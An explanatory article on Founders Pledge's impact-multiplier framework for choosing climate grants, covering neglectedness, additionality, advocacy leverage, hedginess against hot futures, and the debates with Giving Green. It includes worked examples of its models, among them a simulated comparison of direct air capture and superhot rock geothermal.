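# Founders Pledge's impact multipliers for climate giving

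## Founders Pledge and the origins of the framework

An impact multiplier is a feature of a grant that gives reason to expect more impact per dollar than from the average climate grant. Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that advises entrepreneurs on where to give, uses these features to choose between climate grants whose results nobody can predict precisely. *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy* (Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh, 2021) compares the reasoning to a judgement about road safety. People don't know their own risk of dying on a motorcycle or in a car, because it depends on driving style and local roads as well as national averages, but they still know that the motorcycle is more dangerous and can choose accordingly. Similarly, a donor doesn't know how many tonnes of CO2 a grant will prevent or remove, but has reasons to expect more from an advocacy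 group in a field that most funders ignore than from a popular tree-planting scheme.

Members of Founders Pledge, most of them technology entrepreneurs, promise a percentage of their personal proceeds to charity. By Founders Pledge's count, they have given over $1.7 billion to charities, including almost $298 million to opportunities its researchers had judged high-impact. Anyone can give to its Climate Fund, which opened in 2020. The fund took in nearly $5 million in its first year and had reached $14 million by its third, according to Founders Pledge. It received a single gift of $40 million in 2024, and Founders Pledge's *$178M Over Six Years* (2026) announced another of $60 million from an anonymous donor in 2026. In September 2026, Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund* page reported that the fund had received $178 million from more than 8,100 donors and granted $86 million. The fund aims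 to spend donations within a year, and the $60 million gift would account for most of the $92 million difference between the amounts received and granted.

Johannes Ackva joined Founders Pledge's research team in autumn 2019 and has led the climate work since 2020. His Founders Pledge biography lists a degree in sociology, with a focus on research methods, and five years at a think tank advising decision makers on climate policy.

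### Basic concepts

Cost-effectiveness is the good done per dollar, measured here in tonnes of CO2-equivalent avoided per dollar or, inversely, dollars per tonne. CO2-equivalent converts other greenhouse gases into the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming. Suppose an advocacy group asks for $100,000 to campaign for a rule on cement plants that would avoid a million tonnes of CO2. If the grant were certain to bring the rule about, it would avoid ten tonnes per dollar, at a cost of ten cents per tonne.

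The result is not certain. The group has a theory of change, a chain of steps by which the grant is supposed to lead to its result: the campaign persuades a ministry, parliament passes the rule, and the plants comply. If these steps have chances of 40%, 50% and 50%, each assuming the one before it has succeeded, the whole chain has a 10% chance of success. The expected value of the grant, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is then 100,000 tonnes, which works out to a dollar a tonne. Ackva and colleagues use a coin toss to show why a donor might accept such odds. One option cuts emissions by 10 units for certain. The other cuts them by 30 units on heads and by nothing on tails, which averages 15. The coin toss is the better bet for a donor who cares about the average, even though it achieves nothing half the time.

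Additionality is the degree to which an outcome would not have happened without the grant. If there is an even chance that another foundation would have paid for the cement campaign, the expected 100,000 tonnes fall to 50,000 and the cost per tonne doubles to two dollars. In a 2023 post on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, Founders Pledge's climate team considers additionality at three points: whether the money would have come anyway, whether another organisation would have done much the same work, and whether other policies would have avoided the same emissions. If the odds are even on each and the three are independent, the cost per tonne rises from one dollar to eight. The team therefore holds that judging an intervention's effectiveness is less than half the job in a field as crowded as climate.

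Neglectedness is how little money and attention a solution receives compared with the share of the problem it could solve. If cleaner cement and electric cars could each remove 5% of emissions, and donors gave $5 million a year to cement and $100 million to cars, cement would be twenty times as neglected. A technology with no prospects may also get $5 million and deserve less, so low funding alone is not a reason to give more.

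### From tonnes per dollar to multipliers

Founders Pledge's climate research began by evaluating individual charities. In *Climate change*, Halstead (2018) reviewed the science, politics and economics of the problem and recommended two charities that work on policy: the Clean Air Task Force (CATF), a US advocacy group, and the Coalition for Rainforest Nations, which takes part in the UN negotiations on forests. Halstead estimated a cost per tonne of emissions averted for each. The Coalition's ranged from $2.60 on the most cautious assumptions to $0.03 on the most optimistic, a nearly ninetyfold difference.

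The charity analysts at SoGive disputed numbers like these in *Why we think the Founders Pledge report overrates CfRN*. They argued that the report rated the Coalition's record and prospects too highly and understated the risks to REDD+, the UN forest-protection scheme at the centre of the Coalition's work. SoGive acknowledged that those risks might have been harder to see in 2018.

A commenter from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory raised a different objection under *New research on effective climate charities*, the Founders Pledge post that announced the report. Halstead had ranked technologies partly by neglectedness, which favoured nuclear power over solar and wind. The commenter argued that philanthropists had left nuclear power because it could not compete on cost. On that view, the lack of funding was a sign of low promise, but the report had counted it in nuclear power's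 favour. Halstead answered that nuclear power would need a large role in a decarbonised electricity system, and that even a small chance of making it cheap in many countries would be very valuable, though he conceded that CATF's attempt would probably fail. The 2021 guide acknowledges this weakness in the use of neglectedness. It treats low funding as a mixed signal and looks for a further reason, such as ideological bias among donors, before calling a field neglected.

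Ackva first set out the team's views in a 2020 talk, *An update to our thinking on climate change*, which shifted attention from individual charities to the traits that good ones share. He started from "leverage on global emissions" and explained that CATF was chosen because it combined work on neglected technologies, a focus on innovation, and the use of advocacy. Founders Pledge's *Climate change report* (2020) generalized this into a recommendation to support advocacy for innovation in neglected low-carbon technology. The report already used the phrase "impact multiplier", but only for the benefits of donors pooling their money.

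The November 2021 guide made the multipliers central to the method. It was a response to a rapid rise in climate funding. Foundations had given roughly $2 billion to climate work in 2020, and Ackva and colleagues expected that figure almost to double in 2021, so an extra dollar to a well-known organisation would probably achieve less than before. They listed multipliers, including neglectedness, advocacy and patience, and checked four theories of change against the list. The list was meant to show where to search and how surprised to be by a promising find, but it did not replace close examination of the grant itself.

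The climate team later described the guide as a "methodological turn" away from bottom-up estimates for individual charities. Founders Pledge argued in a 2023 post that such estimates involve too many choices of model and input to support a claim of high impact. Many of the big unknowns, such as how much more advocacy achieves than direct work, apply to many grants alike, so they matter less when comparing grants. The post also announced a quantitative model that gives each multiplier a range of values and simulates thousands of possible states of the world. A fuller explanation, *How We Think about Expected Impact in Climate Philanthropy*, followed in November 2023, according to the dates in Founders Pledge's *Climate News & Research*. After the war between the United States and Iran disrupted Europe's energy politics in 2026, Founders Pledge used a new impact model to estimate how much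 of its giving should move to Europe.

### Other rules of thumb in effective altruism

Founders Pledge belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and time do the most good. The movement's best-known rule of thumb scores a problem on its scale, its neglectedness and its tractability, meaning how much progress extra effort would bring. Applied to whole causes, the rule counts against climate change because the world already spends about a trillion dollars a year on it, by the 2021 guide's estimate. Ackva calls it "generally a well-saturated space" in Founders Pledge's *How we work with the world's most effective climate charities*.

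The climate framework keeps neglectedness as a criterion but applies it to areas within climate rather than to climate as a whole. Because climate spans the whole world economy, it can attract a trillion dollars and still include areas that almost nobody funds. According to Founders Pledge, China produces nearly a third of global emissions but receives less than 6% of climate philanthropy. Donors to a cause such as farmed animal welfare, which is short of money nearly everywhere, can skip the search for neglected areas, but for climate donors that search is most of the work of choosing where to give.

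Ackva gave a more general reason in a comment under the 2023 post. Ackva argued that scale, neglectedness and tractability are useful for a first look at a problem, but that researchers in each cause then tend to use their own methods and stop comparing across causes. Ackva wanted concepts for the stage between the two, and suggested splitting neglectedness into parts that a researcher can estimate separately: whether the easiest opportunities are already taken, whether another funder would fund the work, and whether another group would do it.

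The framework takes its tolerance of failure from hits-based giving, in which a donor backs projects that will probably fail because a rare success can make up for the rest. Ackva and colleagues agree that a donor who insists on certainty will give up most of the available impact. Donors still have to decide which risky projects to back, and the multipliers help with that choice. The guide is also cautious in its claims, and calls a grant extremely cost-effective only if it still looks so under assumptions that Ackva and colleagues believe are too pessimistic.

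The framework most closely resembles the argument in Thomas Kwa's *Effectiveness is a conjunction of multipliers* (2022), which imagines a software engineer named Ana who spends a tenth of her $150,000 salary on socks for colleagues. Kwa estimates that giving the socks to a local homeless person would do 40 times as much good, and that giving them to the poorest people in the world would increase the good another tenfold. Giving cash instead of socks doubles the result, and giving malaria nets instead of cash multiplies it by eight. Four more steps, including a switch to animal welfare and a better-paid job, bring the product to about 20 million. Because the factors multiply, Ana loses 90% of the total if she misses a single tenfold step.

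Kwa's post appeared four months after the guide, so the climate team did not get the idea from it, but the 2023 post quotes Kwa's title as a summary of the team's view. Founders Pledge's approach differs from Kwa's in two large ways. It takes a donor's concern for climate as given, which removes the gains that Ana makes by changing whom to help. Ackva and colleagues also warn that some of their multipliers overlap, so a donor should multiply only the independent ones.

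The 2023 post uses a comparison from global health to support its emphasis on broad features, since most of the improvement there comes before anyone has studied a particular charity. By the team's figures, moving a donation from poor people in a rich country to the poorest people in the world multiplies its impact by at least 100. Switching from GiveDirectly, which hands out cash, to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, multiplies it by about another ten.

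Some people doubt that the gaps are so wide. A commenter on Kwa's post cited two essays by the researcher Brian Tomasik, including *Why Charities Usually Don't Differ Astronomically in Expected Cost-Effectiveness*. Someone replied, largely agreeing, that the unintended consequences of the socks, good or bad, are probably at least a thousandth as large as the effects of founding a charity, which would rule out a factor of 20 million. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has also argued that solutions within one cause differ less than effective altruists often claim. Estimation errors can also make the gaps look wider than they are, since the charity at the top of any ranking is likely to owe part of its place to an error in its favour.

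In 2020, Ackva said that the best charities were 10 to 100 times better than the worst or even the average ones, and the guide predicts "vast impact differentials" between climate grants. But to avoid false precision, the guide doesn't give numbers for most of its multipliers, so in 2021 the case for vast gaps rested more on argument than on measured results. If the gaps are smaller, the method might still rank grants in the same order, but donors would gain less by following it.

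### Giving multipliers

Founders Pledge also uses the word "multiplier" for something else. A giving multiplier is an organisation whose main product is donations to other charities. Flynn-Do (2022), in *Giving Multipliers*, scores such organisations with a short formula:

net multiplier = gross multiplier × labour factor × quality factor

The gross multiplier is the money an organisation raises that donors would not otherwise have given, divided by its running costs. In Flynn-Do's example, an organisation raises $100 on costs of $10, so its gross multiplier is 10. The labour factor allows for what the staff could have earned and given away in other jobs. Seven of the ten employees have promised to give away part of their income, and Flynn-Do assumes an opportunity cost of twice their salary, so the factor is 1 / (1 + 0.7 × 2), or about 0.42. The quality factor discounts money that goes to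 weaker charities. Of the $100, $30 goes to charities given full weight, $50 to charities given half weight and $20 to charities given a tenth, for an average of 0.57. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 2.4, so a dollar spent on the fundraiser brings top charities the equivalent of $2.40. Flynn-Do warns that the estimates could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

An impact multiplier is a feature of a grant, not an organisation, and a grant can have several without raising money for anyone else.

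### Global catastrophic risks

The 2023 post lists global catastrophic risks, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, among the areas where the work on multipliers had already been useful. It places climate between the extremes of global health, where randomised trials can test a programme, and work on risks from AI, where it is often unclear whether an intervention helps or harms. The method requires at least knowing whether a grant does good, since multiplying the effect of a harmful grant increases the harm.

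The principles that Founders Pledge now lists for all its causes closely resemble its climate principles. Founders Pledge looks for work that holds up in the worst cases, that draws on resources society already has, and that other donors neglect for bad reasons. Its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund applies these principles to nuclear war, pandemics and unsafe AI.

Nuclear war offers the clearest parallel with climate. Hannah Yang of Founders Pledge explains in a review of its largest grants that most funders in the field try to stop wars from starting, and that few had paid for work on what happens if deterrence fails. The organisation's research had found that escalation was one of the largest sources of nuclear risk, so in 2023 it committed $2.5 million to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace for a three-year project on keeping a limited nuclear exchange from growing into an all-out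 one. In May 2025 the fund granted a further $400,000 to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies and the American Enterprise Institute for research on how to end a nuclear war.

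## The case for each multiplier

### What other donors avoid

Several of the multipliers in the 2021 guide depend on the habits of other donors. If most donors favour the same causes, dislike risk and want quick results, a donor who does the opposite should find good grants that nobody has funded. Ackva and colleagues combined foundation data with the large pledges of 2021 to see where the money was going. Their best guess was that public engagement on climate in the United States received about $198 million a year, and cleaner US industry about $8 million. Industry worldwide got around 2% of foundations' climate giving, although steel and cement are among the hardest sectors to decarbonise.

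Neglectedness raises impact in two ways. A grant in a neglected field is more likely to be additional, meaning that it doesn't replace money that would have come anyway, and the first group to advocate a solution usually achieves more than the second. Ackva and colleagues think that choosing a neglected field over a popular one can easily make a grant ten times as likely to be additional. That is possible only if the popular field is so crowded that a grant there has at most a 10% chance of being additional. If the chance is 30%, moving to a neglected field can raise it by a factor of 3.3 at most, to 100%.

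Low funding may also be a sign that a technology has little promise, as the 2018 argument over nuclear power showed. Besides looking for bias among donors, the guide relies on expert assessments of how much a technology matters. These assessments are the more important check, because a movement can be biased against a technology that is also too expensive.

Risk neutrality means judging grants by expected value alone. It counts as a multiplier because the average climate donor prefers options that look certain, such as carbon offsets, which leaves riskier but better grants underfunded. Ackva and colleagues add that this certainty is often an illusion. A planted tree may not survive, and the landowner might have planted it anyway.

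Warming depends mainly on cumulative emissions, so the case for patience is that a donor should prefer avoiding two tonnes in 2030 to avoiding one tonne in 2021. Critics reply that distant emissions are harder to influence. Ackva and colleagues doubt this, because cheap renewables resulted from decisions made some forty years earlier, and because a power plant's design is easier to change before it is built. But the choice between one tonne and two assumes that both forecasts are equally reliable, and forecasts are usually less reliable further into the future.

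### Advocacy and the size of public budgets

Ackva and colleagues regard advocacy as the most compelling use of a climate donor's money. Some changes, such as new transmission lines and licensing rules for reactors, need government action. Public policy and early public investment also shape what private companies do later. Because advocacy is abstract and its results are hard to attribute, individual donors probably give it too little. Ackva and colleagues accept that a campaign in a crowded debate may achieve nothing or provoke a backlash, so they limit their claim to neglected approaches and to groups with a good record of influencing policy.

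The other main reason is leverage, the use of a small sum to redirect a much larger one. The guide compares about $10 billion a year of climate philanthropy with about $1 trillion of public climate spending, a ratio of 100. The $1 trillion is probably too high, because elsewhere in the guide Ackva and colleagues use the same figure for all the world's climate spending. They reached it by adding an allowance for pandemic stimulus and for omissions such as nuclear power to the Climate Policy Initiative's count of about $630 billion, which includes private investment. If half of the $630 billion was public, the ratio falls to about 32, or to 63 if philanthropy was only $5 billion, the low end of the guide's range.

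Even an accurate ratio would not be the return on advocacy. It shows how much public money exists for each philanthropic dollar, whereas the return depends on how much of that money one more dollar of advocacy would move, and how much better the government would then spend it. Suppose a $1 million campaign tries to move $100 million of public spending to a better technology:

- With a 20% chance of success, the campaign moves $20 million in expectation.
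- If there is an even chance that the government would have made the change anyway, $10 million of that is additional.
- If the money does twice as much good in its new use, half of its value there is a gain, which is worth $5 million.

The campaign has done as much good as spending $5 million directly on the better technology, so a budget ratio of 100 yields a multiplier of five. Founders Pledge's 2023 model gives advocacy a multiplier of 5 to 20, which is much easier to defend than 100. The multiplier can also exceed the budget ratio, since a rule on cement plants can cut emissions without moving much public money.

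### Changes that last and spread

Some decisions reinforce themselves, as when a subsidy creates demand, which lowers the cost and creates more demand. Countries also copy each other's carbon taxes and climate laws. Ackva and colleagues call these trajectory changes and count them as a multiplier because a small push at the right moment can have effects for decades. Their main worry is that everyone else can recognise the right moment too. Founders Pledge paid to publicise a report on innovation policy around COP26, the 2021 UN climate summit, and coverage reached an estimated four million people. The team could not tell whether the summit had helped the report or drawn attention away from it. The team also doubts that anyone can trace how spreading policy ideas affects emissions, but still considers such work promising.

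Global diffusion of technology is the best-documented kind of trajectory change. Germany subsidised solar panels when they were extremely expensive, and it is not very sunny, so the policy barely reduced German emissions. But it helped make panels cheap for everyone. The guide cites an estimate by Gerarden (2017) that 32% of the solar adoption caused worldwide by more efficient panels would not have happened without the German subsidies. Ackva and colleagues expect the eventual emissions reductions to reach billions of tonnes a year globally, compared with hundreds of millions at most in Germany.

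Support for a technology matters most early on, when a small amount of new capacity can cut its cost substantially. A technology's learning rate is the percentage by which its cost falls each time its cumulative capacity doubles. The guide estimates solar's at about 30%, so a $100 panel would cost $70 after one doubling and $49 after two. When the world has one gigawatt of panels, installing one more gigawatt brings the first of those price cuts, but when it has a thousand, the same percentage cut takes another thousand. For this reason the guide no longer applies the multiplier to ordinary solar panels in rich countries, though it might still apply to newer kinds of solar cell.

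Solar is also an example chosen after it had succeeded. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Ackva disagreed with the suggestion that wind and solar had simply been the most promising technologies from the start. Ackva pointed out that both are intermittent and need a lot of space, and argued that they became cheap because environmentalists liked them enough to sustain high subsidies. On this view, different politics could have made nuclear power cheap. If Ackva is wrong, Germany mostly sped up a fall in cost that would have happened anyway, and the same support for a less promising technology might achieve much less.

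Catalytic growth applies similar reasoning to organisations. Small groups often have excellent policy experts but nobody to raise money, and donors dislike paying for overheads. Ackva and colleagues estimate that funding an organisation's growth could multiply impact by 5 to 10, because the organisation can attract more donations and do more work. They discount this by a factor of 2 to 4, because small organisations may collapse and delay makes more emissions unavoidable. That leaves a multiplier of 1.25 to 5, which they call a very rough estimate. Ackva's example in the 80,000 Hours interview was TerraPraxis, which works on replacing the heat source in coal plants with advanced nuclear reactors. It had two or three people when Founders Pledge first funded it and later formed a consortium that included Microsoft. This is a single success chosen by its funder, so it shows that such growth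 can happen but not how often.

Policy additionality works mostly as a discount. If British law already requires a certain cut in emissions, a donor who pays to insulate British homes may only make the target easier to reach. The same applies to speeding up the end of coal in the European Union. Ackva and colleagues acknowledge that a government might miss its target, or tighten it after good progress, so they discount such work but don't value it at zero. They suggest that cuts in rich countries could easily be about a fifth as additional as cuts elsewhere.

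### Why bad futures count for more

The guide asks donors to minimise climate damage rather than emissions. In the middle damage model that Ackva and colleagues cite, damage rises about fivefold between 1.5°C and 3°C of warming and about eightfold between 3°C and 6°C. They think these models underestimate the damage, but their argument depends only on damage rising faster than temperature. An extra tonne of CO2 does more harm in a hotter world, so a solution that still works there is worth more than the average tonnes it avoids would indicate. Founders Pledge calls this quality "hedginess".

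Very hot futures are probably ones in which climate diplomacy has broken down, wind and solar have fallen short of today's hopes, and emerging economies have grown rich on fossil fuels. More money for solar would do little good in a world where solar has stalled. A cheap reactor or a cheap way to capture carbon could still help, because countries might adopt it without a treaty or a carbon tax.

The guide illustrates the weighting with two extreme paths:

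| | Path to 1–1.5°C | Path to 5°C |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 9.5% | 3% |
| Damage from an extra tonne (coolest path = 1) | 1 | 28 |
| Probability × damage | 0.095 | 0.84 |

The 5°C path is less than a third as likely as the coolest path but counts for almost nine times as much. However, its 3% probability is shaky. Ackva and colleagues started by giving 28 scenarios, only one of which is the 5°C path, an equal probability of about 3.6%. They then adjusted the probabilities to fit energy projections and to allow for conflict between great powers. The energy projections alone would have cut the 5°C path to under 2%. By 2021, forecasters already considered extreme warming much less likely than they once had, and the guide itself gives about 3°C as the most likely outcome on current trends. Still, the 5°C path would count for more than the coolest one unless its probability fell to about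 0.34%.

The bigger weakness is that the comparison leaves out the 23 scenarios between the coolest path and the 5°C path. These have about 87% of the probability, and an extra tonne does at least as much harm in them as on the coolest path. Their combined weight is therefore at least 0.87, which is already more than that of the 5°C path, and the true figure is probably several times higher. The guide's numbers are a good reason to give more weight to hotter futures, but a donor who follows them should also care a great deal about what works at 3°C or 4°C.

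### Innovation advocacy and carbon lock-in

The guide judges a theory of change by how many multipliers it combines. In innovation advocacy, a donor funds a group that argues for public support of a neglected technology such as advanced nuclear power. If the group succeeds, a government pays for demonstration plants, costs fall, and countries with weak climate policies build the plants because they are cheap. The grant gains from leverage over a public budget, from the neglect of the technology, and from diffusion beyond the country that paid. Ackva and colleagues also credit the grant with patience and risk neutrality. But donors neglect innovation partly because its results are slow and uncertain, so multiplying by neglect, patience and risk neutrality would count some of the same advantage more than once.

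The argument is strongest for rich countries. By the guide's figures, the European Union will produce about 7% of this century's emissions but has about 20% of the world's capacity for clean-energy innovation, measured by research spending. Ackva and colleagues estimate an 80% chance that further innovation could avoid at least 100 billion tonnes of emissions worldwide. If the EU's influence is proportional to its research spending, it could affect 20 billion of those tonnes, or about five years of its own emissions.

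The savings may take five to fifteen years to arrive, and any one technology may fail. Ackva and colleagues take more seriously the objection that there may be no room in the market even for a successful new technology. Long-lived plants, infrastructure and rules commit the world to future emissions, a problem known as carbon lock-in. The guide cites a 2019 estimate that existing infrastructure will emit more than 500 billion tonnes over its lifetime, over ten years' worth of global emissions. Many of the coal plants are in Asia and still young, so closing them early would be very expensive even where renewables are cheaper to build. Ackva described climate change to 80,000 Hours as a competition between innovation and lock-in.

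Work to avoid lock-in complements innovation advocacy. The longer a coal plant lasts and the harder it is to convert, the less a cheap new technology can achieve, and the more it matters to prevent the next plant. If old plants turn out to be easy to convert, innovation becomes more valuable and prevention less so, which means a donor who funds both is less likely to see all their grants fail. Founders Pledge looks for ways to avoid lock-in where energy demand is growing and climate policy is weak, especially in industries with expensive, long-lived plants, such as steel and cement.

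Ackva and colleagues admit that advocates may have little influence over these decisions, and that the benefits may stay local, whereas the benefits of innovation spread. Keeping fossil fuels out of a poor country also carries a moral risk, because it can leave people without electricity. They consider ending energy poverty at least as important as limiting climate change, and refuse to fund work that restricts access to energy.

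### Offsets, mass movements and domestic cuts

The framework ranks verified offsets, mass movements and domestic emission cuts low. Giving Green, which also recommends climate charities to effective altruists, has defended all three. Its early recommendations included offsets, CATF and the Sunrise Movement Education Fund, part of a US youth climate movement. In 2021, critics on the EA Forum, including Ackva, argued that Giving Green was recommending much weaker options alongside a strong one.

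Dan Stein of Giving Green defended offsets by comparing climate with global health. Many effective altruists fund health charities because researchers can measure what they deliver, and Stein found it odd that the same people would accept only uncertain policy work in climate. One of the recommended offsets supported efficient cookstoves made by the company BURN, and a randomised trial had measured the stoves' fuel savings. In a 2022 comparison with Founders Pledge, Giving Green added that companies with net-zero targets are often unwilling or unable to fund advocacy. A reliable offset is a good recommendation for such a company, but not for a donor who can give anywhere. Stein agreed that policy work was the better option and that Giving Green's website should make this clearer.

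The dispute over Sunrise was harder to settle. Giving Green gave the movement much of the credit for making climate a priority for Joe Biden, and argued that the new administration would need continued pressure. It thought Sunrise's radical positions could hold a strong coalition together, as those of the civil rights movement and the Tea Party had, while other groups negotiated the details. The critics replied that Giving Green had relied on old funding data when it called activism neglected, although Sunrise's budget had since grown to nearly $10 million. They also feared that Sunrise would polarise climate policy and make bipartisan laws harder to pass, in which case extra donations could do harm.

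Stein answered that almost every grant has some chance of doing harm, and that no data could show whether Sunrise's small chance of fundamental change was worth more than CATF's better chance of gradual change. Comparing them took judgement, which Stein thought a model would only hide behind precise numbers. The critics replied that Giving Green had already made a judgement under the same uncertainty by choosing to recommend Sunrise at all. Founders Pledge later made a criticism similar to Stein's of its own bottom-up estimates, but it did not conclude that the options were impossible to rank.

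Giving Green had also asked more than 50 climate experts where they would put money, and none named CATF unprompted. Ackva replied that most of these experts think about US policy and know little about the value of an extra donation, and said of CATF that "if it were popular with everyone we should not be funding it". This is a fair point about neglectedness, but it makes the framework difficult to test. If experts' praise suggests a charity is already well funded and their silence suggests it is neglected, a survey of experts can hardly count against the framework. Ackva gave more weight to philanthropists who share the approach, such as Bill Gates, but they are not independent judges of it.

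The best evidence for domestic cuts came from Giving Green's 2022 estimates. Giving Green put the cost of avoiding a tonne at $0.22 for Sunrise, $0.54 for Evergreen Collaborative (a small group working on US energy policy) and $3.14 for Rewiring America. It estimated $0.66 for Carbon180, which promotes carbon removal and fits the Founders Pledge approach well. On these estimates, the groups that the framework ranks low do about as well as one it favours. Giving Green warned that only differences of a factor of around ten are meaningful. Its model left out the long-term effects of new technology, which are the main reason to fund Carbon180.

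Giving Green's case is stronger in the United States than it would be in Britain. The discount for policy additionality applies where targets are strict and credible, and the United States has no binding national limit on emissions. Giving Green also argued that rich countries can demand more from others once they have cut their own emissions, but Founders Pledge said it had never seen convincing evidence of that.

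The two organisations have since moved closer together. Giving Green dropped activist groups from its US recommendations in 2021. Its 2025–2026 *List of Top Climate Nonprofits* names CATF, Future Cleantech Architects, the Good Food Institute, Opportunity Green and Project InnerSpace. Founders Pledge has funded the first two, and most of the five work on technologies or sectors that climate donors have tended to overlook, such as geothermal energy, shipping and alternatives to meat. The two organisations' agreement is only modest evidence for the framework, because they belong to the same movement and have commented on each other's work for years.

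Giving Green still sees value in some quick and fairly direct cuts. It estimates that rerouting 5–10% of flights could remove 80% of the warming from contrails, the clouds that form behind aircraft, for about $1.75 per tonne of CO2-equivalent.

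## Comparing grants whose absolute impact is unknown

Ackva, Phelan and colleagues (2023) make the fullest argument that researchers can rank climate grants without knowing how many tonnes of emissions each will avoid, in *How We Think about Expected Impact in Climate Philanthropy*. They start with a single advocacy grant. The chance that no other donor would have paid for the work might be 20% or 60%, a threefold range. They estimate that the grant's effect on policy, the policy's results at home and its effects on the rest of the world are each uncertain by a factor of at least ten. Multiplying these ranges (3 × 10 × 10 × 10) gives a combined uncertainty of at least 3,000-fold. No study can narrow this range much before a donor has to decide, because the grant's impact depends on decades of politics and technology.

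As a measure of the likely error, 3,000 is too high. It is the gap between a case where all four steps turn out at the bottom of their ranges and one where all four turn out at the top. In a comment under the post, Vasco Grilo, who has published several cost-effectiveness estimates on the EA Forum, pointed out that independent errors partly offset each other. Grilo assumed that each step follows a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a scale of multiples. If r is the ratio between a step's 95th and 5th percentiles, the same ratio R for the whole chain is:

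ln R = √[(ln r₁)² + (ln r₂)² + (ln r₃)² + (ln r₄)²]

For steps of 3, 10, 10 and 10, R is about 63. Ackva agreed that the expected uncertainty was not 3,000-fold, but replied that the narrower range was still too wide to show whether a grant met a fixed standard. With a 63-fold range, a grant with a middle estimate of $1 a tonne could easily cost 13 cents or $8 a tonne. Ackva added that realistic cases have seven or more uncertain steps. Grilo's formula gives a range of about 440-fold for seven independent tenfold steps.

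### When a shared uncertainty cancels

Suppose a steel group and a cement group both want to lobby the same government for subsidies. A dollar of lobbying there might move anywhere from $1 to $100 of public money. The steel subsidy would avoid a tonne for every $50 spent, and the cement subsidy a tonne for every $10. A dollar given to the steel group then avoids between 0.02 and 2 tonnes, and a dollar given to the cement group between 0.1 and 10. The ranges overlap a great deal, but the cement grant is five times better whatever the lobbying achieves. If S is the public money that a dollar of lobbying moves, then:

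cement impact / steel impact = (S × 1/10) / (S × 1/50) = 5

S cancels because it is the same for both grants. If the cement group works in another country, its lobbying has a different effect, and the ratio becomes 5 × S(cement) / S(steel). A dollar of lobbying might move $100 for steel and $1 for cement, which would make the cement grant 20 times worse. If the two effects are independent and lognormal, each with a 90% chance of lying between $1 and $100, the cement grant has about a 79% chance of being better, compared with certainty when S is the same for both. The same problem arises when grants support different technologies or work by different mechanisms.

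Most real pairs of grants share some uncertainties. Ackva and colleagues give the example of a charity that promotes alternative proteins and one that works on cleaner cement. For both, it is uncertain how often advocacy succeeds and how much early public support matters. But uncertainty about whether a particular ministry will back alternative proteins affects only the first.

Comparing two grants is easier than estimating the absolute impact of either one only if the two estimates share much of their uncertainty. If both impacts are equally uncertain on a logarithmic scale and have a correlation of ρ on that scale, the variance of their log ratio is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of either log estimate. The comparison is therefore more certain than either estimate when ρ is above 0.5 and less certain when it is below.

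### Direct air capture against superhot rock

Ackva and colleagues demonstrate the method on two fictional groups. Organisation A promotes direct air capture, which uses machines to filter CO2 from the air, and works in Europe. Organisation B promotes superhot rock geothermal energy, which draws heat from very deep rock, and works in the United States. The comparison uses seven attributes:

| Attribute | A: direct air capture, Europe | B: superhot rock, United States |
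|---|---|---|
| Advocacy | 1 | 1 |
| Innovation as theory of change | 1 | 1 |
| Technology | Narrower range | Wider range, but more cost-effective in over 90% of simulations |
| Region's capacity for innovation | About equal | About equal, more uncertain |
| Hedginess | 20th–40th percentile | 60th–80th percentile |
| Strength of the organisation | About equal, more uncertain | About equal |
| Funding additionality | Slightly lower | Slightly higher, more uncertain |

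For each attribute, the model draws a value for how much the attribute is worth, called a "state of the world", and multiplies it by a score for how far the organisation has that attribute. Advocacy, for example, has a range of 5 to 20, and in a simulation where the model draws 12, both groups get 12 × 1. The model then multiplies each group's seven results together and repeats the process with new draws.

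The numbers for technology come from a separate tool, which starts with the public money that advocacy might bring to a technology. It estimates how much faster the technology's cost would fall, how much more of it the world would build, and how many extra tonnes of emissions that would avoid. Dividing the public money by the extra tonnes gives a cost per tonne. Most of the cost estimates for superhot rock are much lower than those for direct air capture, but they range more widely and some are very high.

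The hedginess scores reflect how each technology would fare in the futures with the most climate damage. Direct air capture is expensive, so it needs cooperative governments that are willing to pay, which those futures probably lack. Geothermal plants run in any weather and would be most useful if wind and solar had stalled. Ackva and colleagues call these scores more preliminary than the others. Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report* (2025) still favours solutions that do best "in scenarios where progress is needed most".

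A toy example in the 2021 guide helps to show why hedginess needs its own score. Ackva and colleagues suppose that mainstream clean technologies have an even chance of failing and that the world has an even chance of being on a 6°C path instead of a 3°C one. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 25%. But failure makes a hot future more likely, so the example puts it at 40%. Elsewhere the guide supposes that an extra tonne does 12 times as much harm at 6°C as at 3°C. Now take a backup technology that avoids one tonne only if the mainstream fails, and a companion technology that avoids one tonne only if the mainstream succeeds:

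- The backup prevents 0.1 × 1 + 0.4 × 12 = 4.9 units of harm.
- The companion prevents 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 12 = 1.6 units of harm.

Both avoid half a tonne on average, but the backup does three times as much good.

In the full simulation, A's average value was 3.7 and B's was 123, which makes B about 33 times better, although Ackva and colleagues say about 40 times. B did better than A in 91% of the runs. Ackva and colleagues conclude that many pieces of weak evidence can add up to a fairly confident comparison.

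The example gives only limited support to that conclusion, because most of B's lead comes from one attribute. If the hedginess percentiles are multiplied in directly, they favour B by about 70 to 30, a factor of 2.3. That leaves a factor of about 14, and nearly all of it must come from the technology, since the remaining attributes hardly differ. Superhot rock was already ahead more than 90% of the time on technology alone, so the other six attributes barely changed B's chance of coming out ahead.

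### Average impact and the chance of being better

B has a higher average and a 91% chance of being better, but a grant can lead on one of these measures and trail on the other. Suppose one grant always avoids 2 tonnes, while a riskier one has a 90% chance of avoiding 1 tonne and a 10% chance of avoiding 100. The safe grant is better 90% of the time, but the risky grant averages 10.9 tonnes, more than five times as much. A donor who follows expected value should choose the risky grant. B's results have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very high values pull up the average, so its 33-fold lead depends partly on how well the model captures rare successes.

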